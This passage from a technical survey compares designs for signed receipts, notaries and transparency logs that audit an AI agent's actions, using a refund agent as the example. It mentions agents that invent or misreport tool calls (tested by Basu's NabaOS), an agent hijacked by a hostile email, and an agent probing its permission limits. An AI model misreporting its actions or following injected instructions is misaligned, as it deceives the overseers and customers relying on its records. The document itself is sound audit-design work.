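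The operator still has to tie the key to the right receipt. One way is to use the provisional receipt's hash as the key, since its 64 characters fit within the 255 that Stripe and Lead Bank allow. The software must then use the same receipt for retries, because a new receipt would produce a new key and perhaps a second payment. The bank would also receive the full 6d2f hash with the order at 10:00:01. If the bank keeps it, the operator has outside evidence that the provisional receipt existed before the refund.

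### When the software cannot save a receipt

The disk may be full when the software tries to save the provisional receipt. The operator has to decide in advance whether the refund should then wait or go ahead.

If the software blocks actions it can't record, no refund goes out without a prior record. But a failure in the recording system can then halt the whole business, and someone who can fill the disk can stop every refund. If the software lets these actions proceed, customers get their money, but an attacker can act without a record by breaking the recorder first.

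Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, leaves this choice to each operator but requires the software to report every failure to record, because a silently lost record later looks just like an action that never happened. If recording fails after an action such as a bank payment, it is too late to block the action. The software can only withhold the result from the agent, so that the agent doesn't take further steps based on an unrecorded payment.

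Blocking seems right for payments and deletions, because a delayed refund does much less harm than an untraceable one. For reading a catalogue, the software can carry on and report the fault. Some serious actions should probably also go ahead because they are urgent. For example, an agent that freezes a bank account during a theft shouldn't wait for somebody to free up disk space.

### Completing only the favourable receipts

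Under commit-then-prove, an operator can commit to many claims in advance and complete only those that turn out well. Hashes and signatures cannot prevent this.

Suppose an operator wants to advertise an agent that predicts whether share prices will rise or fall. For ten shares there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of predictions. The operator signs a provisional receipt for each set and anchors all the hashes on Monday. On Friday it completes the one receipt whose ten predictions were all correct and says nothing about the other 1,023. The completed receipt is genuine and did exist on Monday, so a customer who sees only this one will think the agent can predict the market.

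The same trick works in a dispute over a payment. If the operator is unsure whether the shop wanted to refund 4,200 or 2,400 euros, it can sign a provisional receipt for each amount and then order the bank to refund 4,200. When the shop complains, the operator produces the receipt for 2,400 and blames the bank. This fails if the bank received the hash of the 4,200 receipt as the idempotency key.

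A simpler version is to complete the receipts for successes and leave those for failures provisional. Suppose an agent has 100 provisional receipts, of which 92 are followed by a "succeeded" receipt and eight have no follow-up. The operator can say that all 92 completed refunds succeeded, but the true success rate across all 100 may be anywhere from 92 to 100 per cent. Msebenzi calls a chain that contains only successes "survivorship-biased" and requires records of blocked, denied, failed and timed-out actions too.

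The best defence is to require an outcome receipt within a fixed time after each provisional receipt expires, and for the reader to count any missing one as a failure. Permanent "unknown" results should also count as failures, or the operator will use that label to hide bad results. If the notary receives each provisional receipt's hash before the action, it can also track which results are still due. All of this depends on the reader knowing that there were 100 provisional receipts to begin with. Sirkkavaara tries to ensure this with a running count inside the receipts.

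### How published designs join the two halves

Published designs differ in how much of a record they leave if the software crashes mid-action. Vaara comes closest to the sequence above, with a decision receipt signed before the action and an execution receipt signed afterwards. Sirkkavaara specifies that the execution receipt contains the decision receipt's hash and repeats its nonce, so a checker can confirm the pair without contacting the issuer. However, the only results the format allows are "executed" and "refused". If a refund timed out, the operator could not truthfully enter either one and would have to leave the pair incomplete until the bank answered.

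AIR Blackbox, an open-source tool, puts both halves in one document. Its developer, Shotwell, explains in *Building Bilateral Receipts for AI Agent Actions* that a program called the gate checks the action against a file of rules and signs the authorisation. After the action, the gate adds a hash of the result and a second signature, which also covers the first. The original signature stays valid, so the objection to editing a receipt doesn't apply. But the sample code doesn't explicitly save the authorisation before running the action, so whether it survives a crash depends on what the gate does internally. Shotwell reports more than 3,500 full cycles of authorising, sealing and checking per second on an Apple processor. At that speed, signing would add less than a third of a millisecond to each refund.

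In Dembowski's (2026) *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, the software also starts a receipt before the action and marks it "pending". After the action, it edits, signs and saves the receipt. If the server fails between the action and the save, the specified steps leave no signed or saved receipt of the attempt, just when the operator needs one. The software signs and saves only denials before it continues. Dembowski claims that the absence of a denial proves the software never consulted the policy. This is wrong, because an allowed action also leaves no denial.

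The two remaining designs start recording after the action. In Msebenzi's record type, evidence.action, the operator signs a description of what happened along with a hash of the request. A field in the record should point to an earlier authorisation, but the draft states that this link does not work yet. In the existing software, the field is either absent or refers to the record itself. Morrow and Sogomonian tie their execution receipt to the original request through a unique identifier. The identifier shows which request the receipt is about but, unlike a hash, does not fix the request's contents, so the signed receipt has to repeat the inputs.

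| Design | Signed before the action | Link between request and result | Who signs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirkkavaara's Vaara | Decision receipt | Hash and nonce of the decision receipt | Whoever issues the execution receipt; the operator may do so |
| Shotwell's AIR Blackbox | Authorisation | Second signature covers the first | The same gate that signed the authorisation |
| Dembowski's Proof-of-Behavior | Denials only | One document, edited and then signed | The agent's own key |
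| Msebenzi's evidence.action | Nothing | Hash of the request | The operator |
| Morrow and Sogomonian's execution receipt | Nothing | Identifier of the request | The system that acted, or a trusted component |

None of the five requires a party independent of the operator to sign the result. Dembowski suggests a separate signing service as an optional protection, and Morrow and Sogomonian's wording would let a bank sign if it carried out the request. Vaara even permits signatures made with a shared secret, so anyone who can check such a receipt can also forge one. An operator that signs both halves can produce a correctly linked pair for a refund that the bank never made. In Figuera's Sello, by contrast, the bank would use its own key to sign what it received.

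## Independent notaries and what each can truthfully sign

A bank's signature on a refund record is stronger evidence than a second signature from the operator because the operator can't produce the bank's signature. The strength of the evidence depends on who controls the keys rather than how many there are, since one operator can own them all.

An operator controls a key if it can decide what the key signs, even if it never holds the key. Suppose the operator hires a company that keeps its private key locked away but signs any text the operator sends. The operator can then get a signature on "the bank refunded $40" whether or not the bank did. A notary is independent only if the operator cannot get it to sign a false statement. The company could meet this standard by signing only what it knows, such as "we received this text at 10:06".

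Independence also depends on the dispute. The bank is independent of the software company that runs the shop's agent. But if the bank runs its own agent on its own accounts, it is both the operator and the called service, so its signature is just the operator's signature.

### Four conditions for counting a signature

Farley gives a test that a reader can apply. His receipts can list the evidence behind a decision, and each entry can contain a signature from the source of that evidence. Suppose the operator's receipt for a refund has an entry stating that an identity-checking firm confirmed who the customer was. The operator wrote the entry, including the firm's name, so the reader may count it as independent corroboration only if four conditions all hold:

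1. The entry contains a signature from the firm.
2. The reader gets the firm's public key from outside the receipt, and that key's identifier matches the one in the entry.
3. The reader has its own grounds for believing that the key is outside the operator's control. At the very least, it must differ from the key that signed the receipt.
4. The signature verifies under the firm's key, over the exact claim in the entry.

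Farley designed the test to defeat two forgeries. The operator can copy the identifier of the firm's real key into the entry without having a valid signature from the firm. It can also sign the claim with its own key and present that signature as corroboration. In both cases the receipt itself verifies, because the operator did sign it.

| Condition | Copied key name | Self-corroboration |
|---|---|---|
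| 1. A signature is present | Passes if the operator makes one up | Passes |
| 2. The outside key matches the identifier | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Someone else controls the key | Passes | Fails |
| 4. The signature verifies | Fails | Passes |

A more careful operator could set up a subsidiary called Refund Audit Services, give it a fresh key and publish that key on a separate website. The two keys would differ and the signature would verify, so the reader could detect the trick only by knowing who owns the subsidiary. This is why Farley calls different keys "necessary but not sufficient". Because no calculation can show who controls a notary, the reader has to consult company registers and contracts, or rely on a list of notaries it already trusts.

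Even an honest signature may be unrelated to the action on the receipt. In Farley's format, the firm signs the type of evidence, its state, a reference to its subject and, optionally, a date, but nothing from the receipt that contains the evidence. The operator could therefore attach one genuine identity check to a hundred receipts for refunds to other people. Farley tells readers to judge whether the reference and date fit the action. A notary that vouches for a particular refund should include the hash of that refund's receipt in the text it signs.

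The notary has to sign this text separately, because adding anything to the signed part of a finished receipt would invalidate the operator's signature. Farley recommends the same for anyone who checks a receipt and wants to record the result.

### Keys carried inside a receipt

Some receipt formats include the public key needed to check the signature. This is convenient, but a forger can substitute their own key, so checking the signature against the included key shows only that the two match.

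Farley calls a signature checked only against a key embedded in the receipt "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. After a public test of an earlier draft found this weakness, he added a rule that a checker may use an embedded key only if a trusted source outside the receipt confirms it. That source can be a web address or internet domain tied to the issuer, a separately verifiable identity document, or a key that the checker's own staff installed in advance. Farley also wants checking software to show where it got the key, since "signature valid" means little without that.

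### Keys that the checker shares

A receipt can also be easy to forge if checking it requires the signer's secret. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes receipts protected by an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. The reader checks the code by computing it again with the same key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, as with Vaara's shared-secret option. If the shop and the operator share the key, the shop can tell that a stranger didn't write the receipt, but it can't prove to a court that the operator did, because the shop could have written it itself.

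This is less of a problem for Basu's purpose of catching a language model that invents or misreports its tool calls. The software around the model holds the secret key, makes the calls and creates a receipt for each one. If the model claims that a search found five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. Basu tested the system, NabaOS, on 1,800 simulated agent responses, 1,200 of which contained deliberately inserted errors. It detected 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts, and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. This is useful to someone who trusts the operator but not the model. It offers no protection against the operator, who runs the software and holds the key.

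Basu's text and formula also disagree. According to the text, changing the number of results in a receipt invalidates its code. The formula covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the hashes of the input and output, and the time, but not the number of results. Someone who can edit the stored receipt could therefore change that number from three to five without invalidating the code. To detect the change, a checker would have to recount the results in the original output, whose hash the code does cover.

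### What each kind of notary observes

An independent notary can still sign only what it was in a position to know. This is roughly how the options compare for a refund:

| Notary | What it observes | What it can truthfully sign | What it cannot vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | A hash | "This hash existed by 10:06" | Anything in the receipt |
| Outside proxy | The request and reply | "We sent these bytes to this address and got these back" | What the bank did internally |
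| Notary to an encrypted connection | Part of the connection's set-up and traffic | "This transcript came from a connection to this server" | What the bank did internally |
| Recorder on the agent's machine | What agents report to it | "This agent reported this action" | Whether the action took place |
| Called service | The order and its own handling of it | "We received this order and gave this answer" | Actions at other services |
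| Secure hardware | The program loaded on a machine | "This program was running here" | Whether its actions were right |

A timestamping service signs a hash together with the time. Because it never sees the receipt, the operator doesn't have to disclose the contents, and the service doesn't need to know anything about its users. Its signature can show that a provisional receipt existed before a refund. But the service can't check whether a receipt is true, so its signature on an outcome receipt is not evidence that the bank paid.

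### Proxies and encrypted connections

A proxy can see the traffic itself. ArkForge's *Governance Frameworks Tell You What to Log. They Don't Prove It Happened* (2026) describes a commercial proxy. By the company's account, the agent sends its call to ArkForge along with the real destination's address. ArkForge forwards the call, hashes the request and the response, and signs the receipt with a key that the agent never holds. It also gets a timestamp from an outside authority and records the receipt in Sigstore Rekor.

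ArkForge is the only one of its advertised "Three independent witnesses, none of which are the agent" that sees the call. The other two, the timestamping authority and the log, can help show when the receipt existed, but neither would detect a receipt that ArkForge signed for a call that never happened. The customer also has to let ArkForge handle the request and reply, which for a bank call could include account details. Calls that bypass ArkForge's proxy leave no receipt.

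Who runs the proxy matters more than where it sits. Figuera describes Pipelock, a product that signs receipts from a separate program beside the agent. At the time of his paper, the operator ran that program, and a version with a third-party signer was only planned. Both versions would see the same traffic, but only the third-party one would produce attested receipts.

An operator can also try to prove what passed over an encrypted connection without handing the whole conversation to a proxy. Saving a transcript isn't enough, because the shared-key problem applies here too. Ordinary web encryption, known as TLS, gives both ends of a connection the same secret keys for the messages, so the operator could write a fake reply from the bank and encrypt it correctly.

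In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use Web Proofs, which are TLS transcripts that a notary has vouched for. The operator can reveal parts of a transcript and hide others, such as its access key for the service. The service needs no changes, which is a large advantage over asking every bank to issue receipts. In their tests, calls with a Web Proof typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. They also built a trading agent that produces proofs for each of its decisions.

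Their threat model assumes that the party hosting the agent is fully malicious. The cases they cite, in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, support this assumption. But they also assume that outside services behave as specified, and they leave collusion between a service and the host out of scope. The host can also suppress outputs, so a reader may see only the trades that the host wants to show.

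### Recording on the agent's own machine

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own hardware. What the paper calls the kernel of Zhang's system, PunkGo, is an ordinary program that agents send reports to. It is not the core of an operating system, and it does not watch everything an agent does. When an agent runs a command, it submits hashes of the input and output together with the command's exit code. PunkGo checks that these have the right format, but not that they refer to real content or that the command ever ran.

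PunkGo protects the record only after the agent has submitted it. Zhang tested this by recording five actions and then changing the third directly in the database. The altered event no longer matched its hash, and the proof that it belonged to the log failed. In another test, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted actions and rejected five that exceeded an agent's permissions. The rejected attempts left no entry in the log, so an owner could not tell from it that an agent had been probing its limits.

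PunkGo's overhead is low on a personal computer. On a desktop with an Intel i7 processor, the median time per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, a proof that one entry was present was 448 bytes long and took about 19 milliseconds to generate. The software loads the whole tree of hashes for each proof, so generation slows as the log grows. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries but found it impractical.

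Zhang states that PunkGo does not defend against someone with full administrative control of the machine, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the hashes. This limit is acceptable when the owner runs the agent at home and mainly wants protection from the agent. It is a serious weakness if the software company hosting the shop's refund agent runs PunkGo, because the company has that control.

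A recorder that monitored the operating system would capture more, though not always what an auditor needs. Linux's audit system records events such as opening a file or starting a program. Zhang notes that it can't link an event to a specific one of the agent's tasks, and that an administrator can edit its logs. Zhang suggests comparing these events with the agents' reports, but leaves this for future work.

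### Hardware attestation

Secure hardware can reduce the need to trust whoever administers a machine. Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can sign a statement identifying the program running inside it. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so an operator can't simply invent the statement.

Engineers call this remote attestation, but a bank's signature on a refund is a different kind of attestation. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) distinguishes the state of a platform (what software is running where) from actions (what one party requested and the other did). A processor could truthfully attest that the approved version of the refund agent was running at 10:00, even if that agent had read a hostile email and sent $400 to the wrong person.

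The two kinds work well together when a proxy runs inside secure hardware. The processor can show which program signed the receipts, and the receipts can show what traffic that program handled. Grigor and colleagues found that such a proxy had lower overhead than Web Proofs and was often sufficient for public data such as price feeds. They preferred Web Proofs for calls that contain secrets. The reader of a hardware-backed receipt still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's design.

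### Sello: the called service as notary

The bank is the best-placed notary for a refund because it receives the order and decides what to do with it. Figuera's Sello has four defining properties:

- The called service signs the receipt with its own key.
- It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.
- It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public transparency log, which independent witnesses also check and sign.
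- The owner can find the receipt without help from the agent or its operator.

The encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The bank therefore needs the shop's public key, and it may never have heard of the shop. If the agent could tell the bank which key to use, a hijacked agent could supply its own key, and the shop could not read the receipts.

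Figuera's solution is to put the shop's public key inside the agent's authorisation token, the signed credential that shows the agent has permission to act. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so the agent can't swap the key without invalidating the signature. The token can also list the logs where the shop will look for receipts. An operator that issued its own token could insert its own encryption key in place of the shop's, so someone else, such as the shop or the bank, has to issue the token.

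For a refund, the messages go as follows:

1. The agent sends the order to the bank with its token.
2. The bank verifies the issuer's signature on the token.
3. The bank makes the refund or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the order and the reply, the result ("success", "error" or "denied"), the time and an identifier derived from the token.
5. The bank encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key and signs the encrypted version.
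6. The bank sends it to a log that the token lists, or to one of its own choice if the token lists none.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes that shows the receipt is in the log.

To find its receipts, the shop hashes the token and searches the logs for entries labelled with that hash. For each result it confirms that the entry names the right log, checks the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a separate register and verifies the signature. It then decrypts the receipt. The shop still sees only a hash of the order, so it needs the order itself to confirm the amount. If the operator supplies a false version, its hash won't match.

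Outsiders can't read the receipt, but they can see the token's hash and which service signed the receipt. So they could count how often the holder of one token dealt with a particular bank.

#### Sello's threat model

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's servers and the network path between them and the bank. The attacker can also read the whole public log and submit anything to it, but does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key. Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. Under these assumptions, the attacker can't forge a bank's receipt. The scheme does not address an agent that avoids participating services altogether.

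It also doesn't prevent a bank from lying about its own conduct. A bank can encrypt and sign an old event again to make it look new. Figuera tells owners to merge receipts that have the same signer, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. A dishonest bank could get around this by changing the time. The rule could also merge two real refunds if the bank gave identical replies to identical orders within one second, though a distinct reference number in each reply would prevent this.

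Anyone relying on receipts must also trust whoever signs the register of public keys, because that signer could replace the bank's key with another and make forged receipts pass. In the current version, the register is a signed file that owners may store for up to 24 hours, and Figuera calls it a stopgap. If a bank reports a stolen key, whether a receipt still counts depends on when the log accepted it.

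#### Cost and comparison with other systems

A complete Sello receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. Figuera timed the receipts on an Apple M2 laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The median time was 0.454 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.281 milliseconds to verify one. A bank with 1,000 agent calls a second would need a little under half of one processor core to create the receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

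These are Figuera's own measurements, taken with a mock log inside the same program. Sending a receipt to a real public log takes longer, but he did not measure how much longer. He suggests that the bank reply to the agent at once and send the receipt in the background. The agent then doesn't wait, but if the bank's server crashes before it sends or saves the receipt, a completed refund may have no receipt.

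Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that none of them has a receipt signed by the called service. But he also reports that since version 0.4 of Signet, one of the seven, the server that receives the agent's call signs the response with its own key. That seems to meet his requirement whenever someone other than the agent's operator runs the server. Signet lacks a public log and separate encryption for the owner, so Sello's full combination may still be new.

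### When both parties sign

In Sello, only the bank signs the receipt. The operator could later claim that it sent a different order, and there would be no operator signature on the receipt to contradict it. Two-party designs try to bind both sides.

Mih's exchange between organisations has four steps. The requesting party signs a description of the action, addressed to one recipient and valid for a limited time. The performing party verifies who sent the request and checks it against its rules at the point where the action would take effect. It then signs the result of every rule, its decision, and the hash of the request. Finally, each party signs an acknowledgment that it received the other's record, but this does not mean that it agrees with the contents.

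The design handles refusals well. If the bank declines a $5,000 refund and the operator acknowledges the decision, the operator can't claim later that the bank never answered. The bank also has to list a result for every rule in force, so it can't report only the checks the request passed. Each request may receive only one such answer, and repeating the action requires a new request. Mih has not yet fixed the exact data format, so two companies could follow the current draft and still be unable to read each other's records.

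xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, has a different pair of signers: the agent that made the call and the caller that gave it the task. For the refund, these are the operator's agent and the shop. The agent's software fills in the receipt and sends it to the shop's software, which can add a signature or decline. This needs no cooperation from the bank, so it is easier to introduce than Sello. But the shop did not see the bank's reply either. Its signature means that it accepts the record as describing a task it delegated, and does not establish that the bank paid.

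The XAIP format also lets the agent and the caller have the same identity when nobody delegated the task, so a receipt could have two valid signatures from one party. xkumakichi warns that when the two signers share an operator or a key management system, their signatures do not come from two independent observers. Farley's third condition would catch this, but software that only counts signatures would not.

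In both designs, the value of a signature depends on knowing which organisation holds the key. Mih requires a credential that traces back to an authority the reader chooses to accept, and he rules out trusting whatever key a party first uses.

### Who signs last

When two parties exchange signatures, one of them has to sign last. If the operator signs a request for a 4,200-euro refund and sends it to the bank, the bank has proof of the request and can withhold its own signature. If the bank signs first, the operator can withhold its signature instead. Acknowledgments don't help, because one party has to send the last acknowledgment too.

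This is the problem of fair exchange. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) uses Asokan's (1998) definition, under which either each side ends up with the item it expected or neither learns anything further about the other's item. It also cites Pagnia and Gärtner's (1999) result that two parties cannot guarantee this without a third party. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) relies on the same result for contracts and has the trusted third party resolve disputes.

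A notary can fill this role by collecting signatures from the operator and the bank, then forwarding each to the other party once it has both. Neither side gains anything by stopping early. The notary could still favour one side, for example by forwarding the bank's signature to the operator and withholding the operator's from the bank.

Some designs try to reduce this reliance on one trusted party. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes how a blockchain program can take over the third party's role, so that no single organisation performs it. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* describes how tamper-resistant devices can enforce a third party's rules without contacting that party.

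Repeated dealings can also discourage false signatures. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) studies parties who cheat when it benefits them but want to keep trading. It counts a protocol as safe if no alliance can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. A bank that handles refunds for an operator every day has good reason not to cheat over one signature. The incentive is much weaker for an operator about to close down.

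Refund receipts pose a further difficulty because a notary cannot hold back and release the refund itself, as it could a signature. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) studies the closest case, in which one person pays another and wants a signed receipt in return. It aims to make the payment and the signature a single fair exchange, which ideally either side could end at any point without depending on the other. An ordinary bank refund is not tied to its receipt in this way, so the money can move without the receipt ever arriving.

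Mih's draft records whether an exchange broke off because the requester could not confirm delivery, the other party let the time limit pass, or the other party refused to sign. He does not claim that this removes the problem. The requester can enter its signed half in a public log, which shows that it made the request in that form. But the note that the bank refused to sign may be only the requester's claim. A relay that forwards messages could provide a signed delivery receipt, and Mih wants the recipient to countersign it. This gives better evidence of delivery, but the recipient can withhold that signature too.

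### Collusion, overstatement and several notaries

A notary's signature cannot prevent fraud if the notary agrees to lie. If the operator and the bank both want to hide a $400 refund, they can produce matching records for $40, and every signature will verify. xkumakichi states that signatures from both parties do not prevent this. They do increase the number of parties who have to take part in the fraud, and they leave signed evidence of it.

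Figuera suggests comparing services as a defence. A real refund might involve the payment bank, the shop's order system and an email provider. If the bank's receipt exists but the other two have no trace of the refund, the auditor has reason to investigate. Figuera doesn't turn this into a formal rule, and the comparison only works when the auditor knows which services should have been involved.

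An honest notary can also mislead readers by signing more than it knows. Suppose a timestamping company receives the operator's outcome receipt and signs "refund of 4,200 euros completed". The company saw only the operator's record, so it should have signed only that it received a record with a certain hash at 10:06. Readers are likely to trust the broader statement more because an independent company signed it, and they may mistake the operator's claim for outside evidence. It is safest for each notary to publish a fixed list of the statements it will sign and the check it makes before signing each one.

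A relying party can reduce the risk from any one notary by requiring signatures from several. Suppose there are three notaries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of signing a false statement. If the relying party requires all three signatures, the chance that a false statement gets through is one in a million. If it accepts any two, the chance rises to about three in 10,000.

Requiring all three signatures also makes delays more common. If each notary is offline 1 per cent of the time, again independently, at least one will be unavailable for about 3 per cent of refunds. If any two signatures are enough, too few notaries will be available for only about 0.03 per cent of refunds. These figures assume the notaries are independent. If one company owns all three, or the operator can pressure all three at once, the chance of a false statement may be 1 per cent or higher under either rule.

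The notaries also need to observe the facts in dispute. Three timestamping services give strong evidence of when a receipt existed, but no evidence that the bank paid. For a 4,200-euro refund, a signature from the bank and one timestamp would be more useful. If the dispute is about whether the bank told the truth, the shop needs a record from the customer's bank, which can state whether the money arrived.

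The relying party should choose acceptable notaries before the action takes place. If the operator chooses them afterwards, it can approach ten and present only the ones that agreed to sign.

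## How a transparency log makes tampering visible

A notary's signature protects only the receipt it covers. If the operator deletes both, an auditor who never saw them has nothing to check. A transparency log keeps many receipts in one append-only record and publishes a single hash that depends on all of them. Anyone who has kept that hash can later check whether somebody changed or removed any of those receipts.

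The usual model for a transparency log comes from web security. Websites identify themselves with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the bank may never find out. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) therefore specifies public logs in which anyone can look for certificates issued in their name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) revises the specification, but the hashing works the same way.

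### A tree over five receipts

A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which is called the root. Suppose a log holds five receipts from the refund agent, r1 to r5. Under the Certificate Transparency formulas, where `||` means joining two pieces of data, the log computes:

```
a = SHA-256(0x00 || r1)
b = SHA-256(0x00 || r2)
c = SHA-256(0x00 || r3)
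d = SHA-256(0x00 || r4)
e = SHA-256(0x00 || r5)

g = SHA-256(0x01 || a || b)
h = SHA-256(0x01 || c || d)
k = SHA-256(0x01 || g || h)

root = SHA-256(0x01 || k || e)
```

```
            root
           /    \
          k      e
        /   \    |
       g     h   r5
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
     |   | |   |
    r1  r2 r3  r4
```

The tree is lopsided because five is not a power of two. The left side always holds the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, here four, and the right side holds the rest. The fifth receipt therefore joins the tree just below the root.

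The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner hashes. Without them, somebody could join a and b, present the result as a receipt, and get a valid proof for it, because its hash would be g. The prefixes give an entry with the same contents a different hash.

If somebody edits r2, its hash b changes, and so do g, k and the root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, describes the same sequence of changes in a tree of four records.

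An inclusion proof lets a reader who has one receipt and the root confirm that the receipt is in the tree, without downloading the others. For r5, the proof is the single hash k. The reader hashes r5 to get e, combines k with e, and compares the result with the root. For r1, the proof is the three hashes b, h and e:

1. The reader hashes r1 to get a.
2. Combining a with b gives g.
3. Combining g with h gives k.
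4. Combining k with e gives the root.

The reader also needs the receipt's position and the size of the tree, which determine whether each hash goes on the left or the right. To pass off an altered r1, a forger would have to find other data that produces the same root, which SHA-256 makes impractical.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a proof needs one hash for each level below the root, so doubling the size of the log adds one more hash. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The 448-byte proof that Zhang measured with 10,000 entries fits this pattern, since 448 bytes is 14 hashes.

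### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log. A reader needs a consistency proof to confirm that a later version still contains everything in an earlier one.

Suppose the shop saved the root when the log held three receipts. That root was SHA-256(0x01 || g || c), because r3 was then alone on the right. The log now holds five, and it sends the shop the hashes c, d, g and e. The shop makes two calculations:

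- It combines g with c and compares the result with the old root it saved.
- It combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with e to get the new root, which it compares with the one the log now publishes.

The same g and c go into both roots, so the first three receipts must be unchanged and in the same order. If someone had edited r2 in the meantime, the new tree would have a different g, and one of the two comparisons would fail.

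If the shop had saved the root at four receipts, it would already have k and would need only e. A consistency proof for a log of n entries has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, the maximum is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

These methods go back to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, which Crosby and Wallach presented at a security conference in 2009. They assumed that the log's operator cannot be trusted. Auditors keep the operator honest by repeatedly demanding proof that particular events are still in the log and that the log matches what they saw before. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it handles incomplete trees.

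Crosby and Wallach reported benchmarks of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. According to Zhang, they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Connecting the oldest record to the newest in an ordinary hash chain of the same length would require a hash for every record in between, or about 2.56 GB at 32 bytes each.

### Split views

A log operator can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two trees and showing them to different readers, which is called a split view or equivocation. For example, the operator could show the shop a tree in which r2 is a $40 refund and show an auditor a tree in which r2 is a $400 refund. Both readers would get valid inclusion proofs, and each tree would be consistent with its own earlier versions.

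The defence starts with a checkpoint, which is the log's signed statement of its size and root hash at one moment. Laurie and colleagues call it a signed tree head. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example a few lines long, containing the log's name, its size of 20,852,163 entries, the root hash, and the signatures.

If the shop and the auditor compare checkpoints, they find that the log signed two different roots for a tree of five receipts. Anyone can verify both signatures, so the pair is proof of misconduct that the log's operator cannot deny. If the checkpoints cover trees of different sizes, they can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the log cannot produce.

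But the shop and the auditor may not know of each other. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange checkpoints, a practice they called gossip, but they left the method for a later document. Without such an exchange, a split view can last indefinitely.

#### Witnesses

Witnesses routinely compare a log's checkpoints. Under the protocol in *tlog witness*, a log sends each new checkpoint to several witnesses along with a consistency proof. Each witness checks that the new checkpoint is consistent with the last one it recorded for that log, and returns a timestamped signature. The log can then give readers a package of the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures, which they can check offline.

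A witness's signature means that this witness has seen only one growing history, though others may exist. A new witness's first signature is weaker evidence than its later ones because the witness has no earlier version of the log to compare against.

Readers therefore need signatures from several witnesses, and the number they require matters. Suppose there are five witnesses:

| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both histories | Consequence |
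|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | None | A split view is possible even if all five are honest |
| 3 of 5 | At least 1 | One corrupt witness is enough |
| 4 of 5 | At least 3 | Three witnesses must be corrupt |

With five witnesses and two required signatures, the log's operator can show one history to two witnesses and a conflicting history to two others, and all four will sign honestly. If three signatures are required, the two histories need six in total, so at least one witness must sign both. This works only if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the shop and the auditor use different lists, the two groups of witnesses may never see conflicting checkpoints.

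#### Monitors

Witnesses don't read the entries, so monitors download the whole log and look for suspicious ones. In the procedure from Laurie and colleagues, a monitor fetches a checkpoint and all the entries, recomputes the root, and confirms that it matches the one in the checkpoint. It then keeps fetching new checkpoints and the entries they add. If the new entries stay unavailable for a long time, the monitor should treat that as misconduct by the log.

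The shop could run a monitor, or pay for one, to search for refunds in its name. This works best if the receipts are readable. If the log holds only hashes, a monitor can confirm that nobody has rewritten it but can't recognise a refund that the shop never ordered. If the receipts are encrypted, as in Sello, only the shop can look for such refunds.

### Logs do not stop false entries

A transparency log detects tampering with entries but does not prevent anyone from submitting a false one. If the operator signs and submits a receipt for a refund that never happened, the log will accept it as long as the signature and format are correct. The inclusion proof and every later consistency proof will be valid.

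Certificate Transparency has the same limit. Laurie and colleagues state that logs don't prevent authorities from issuing bad certificates or detect them. The system relies on website owners to search the logs for certificates in their own names and take action. Banks have a strong incentive to do this. A customer waiting for a $40 refund probably won't search a public log, so the shop, or a service it pays, will likely have to check the log for agent receipts.

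Logging does prevent the operator from quietly withdrawing a false receipt. If the bank's records later contradict the entry, the operator has to explain its signed claim.

### A promise of inclusion and a proof of it

Some logs respond to a submission with a promise to add the entry and make proof of its inclusion available later. In Certificate Transparency, the log must immediately return a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The log adds new entries in batches, and the promise lets the website use its certificate without waiting for the next batch.

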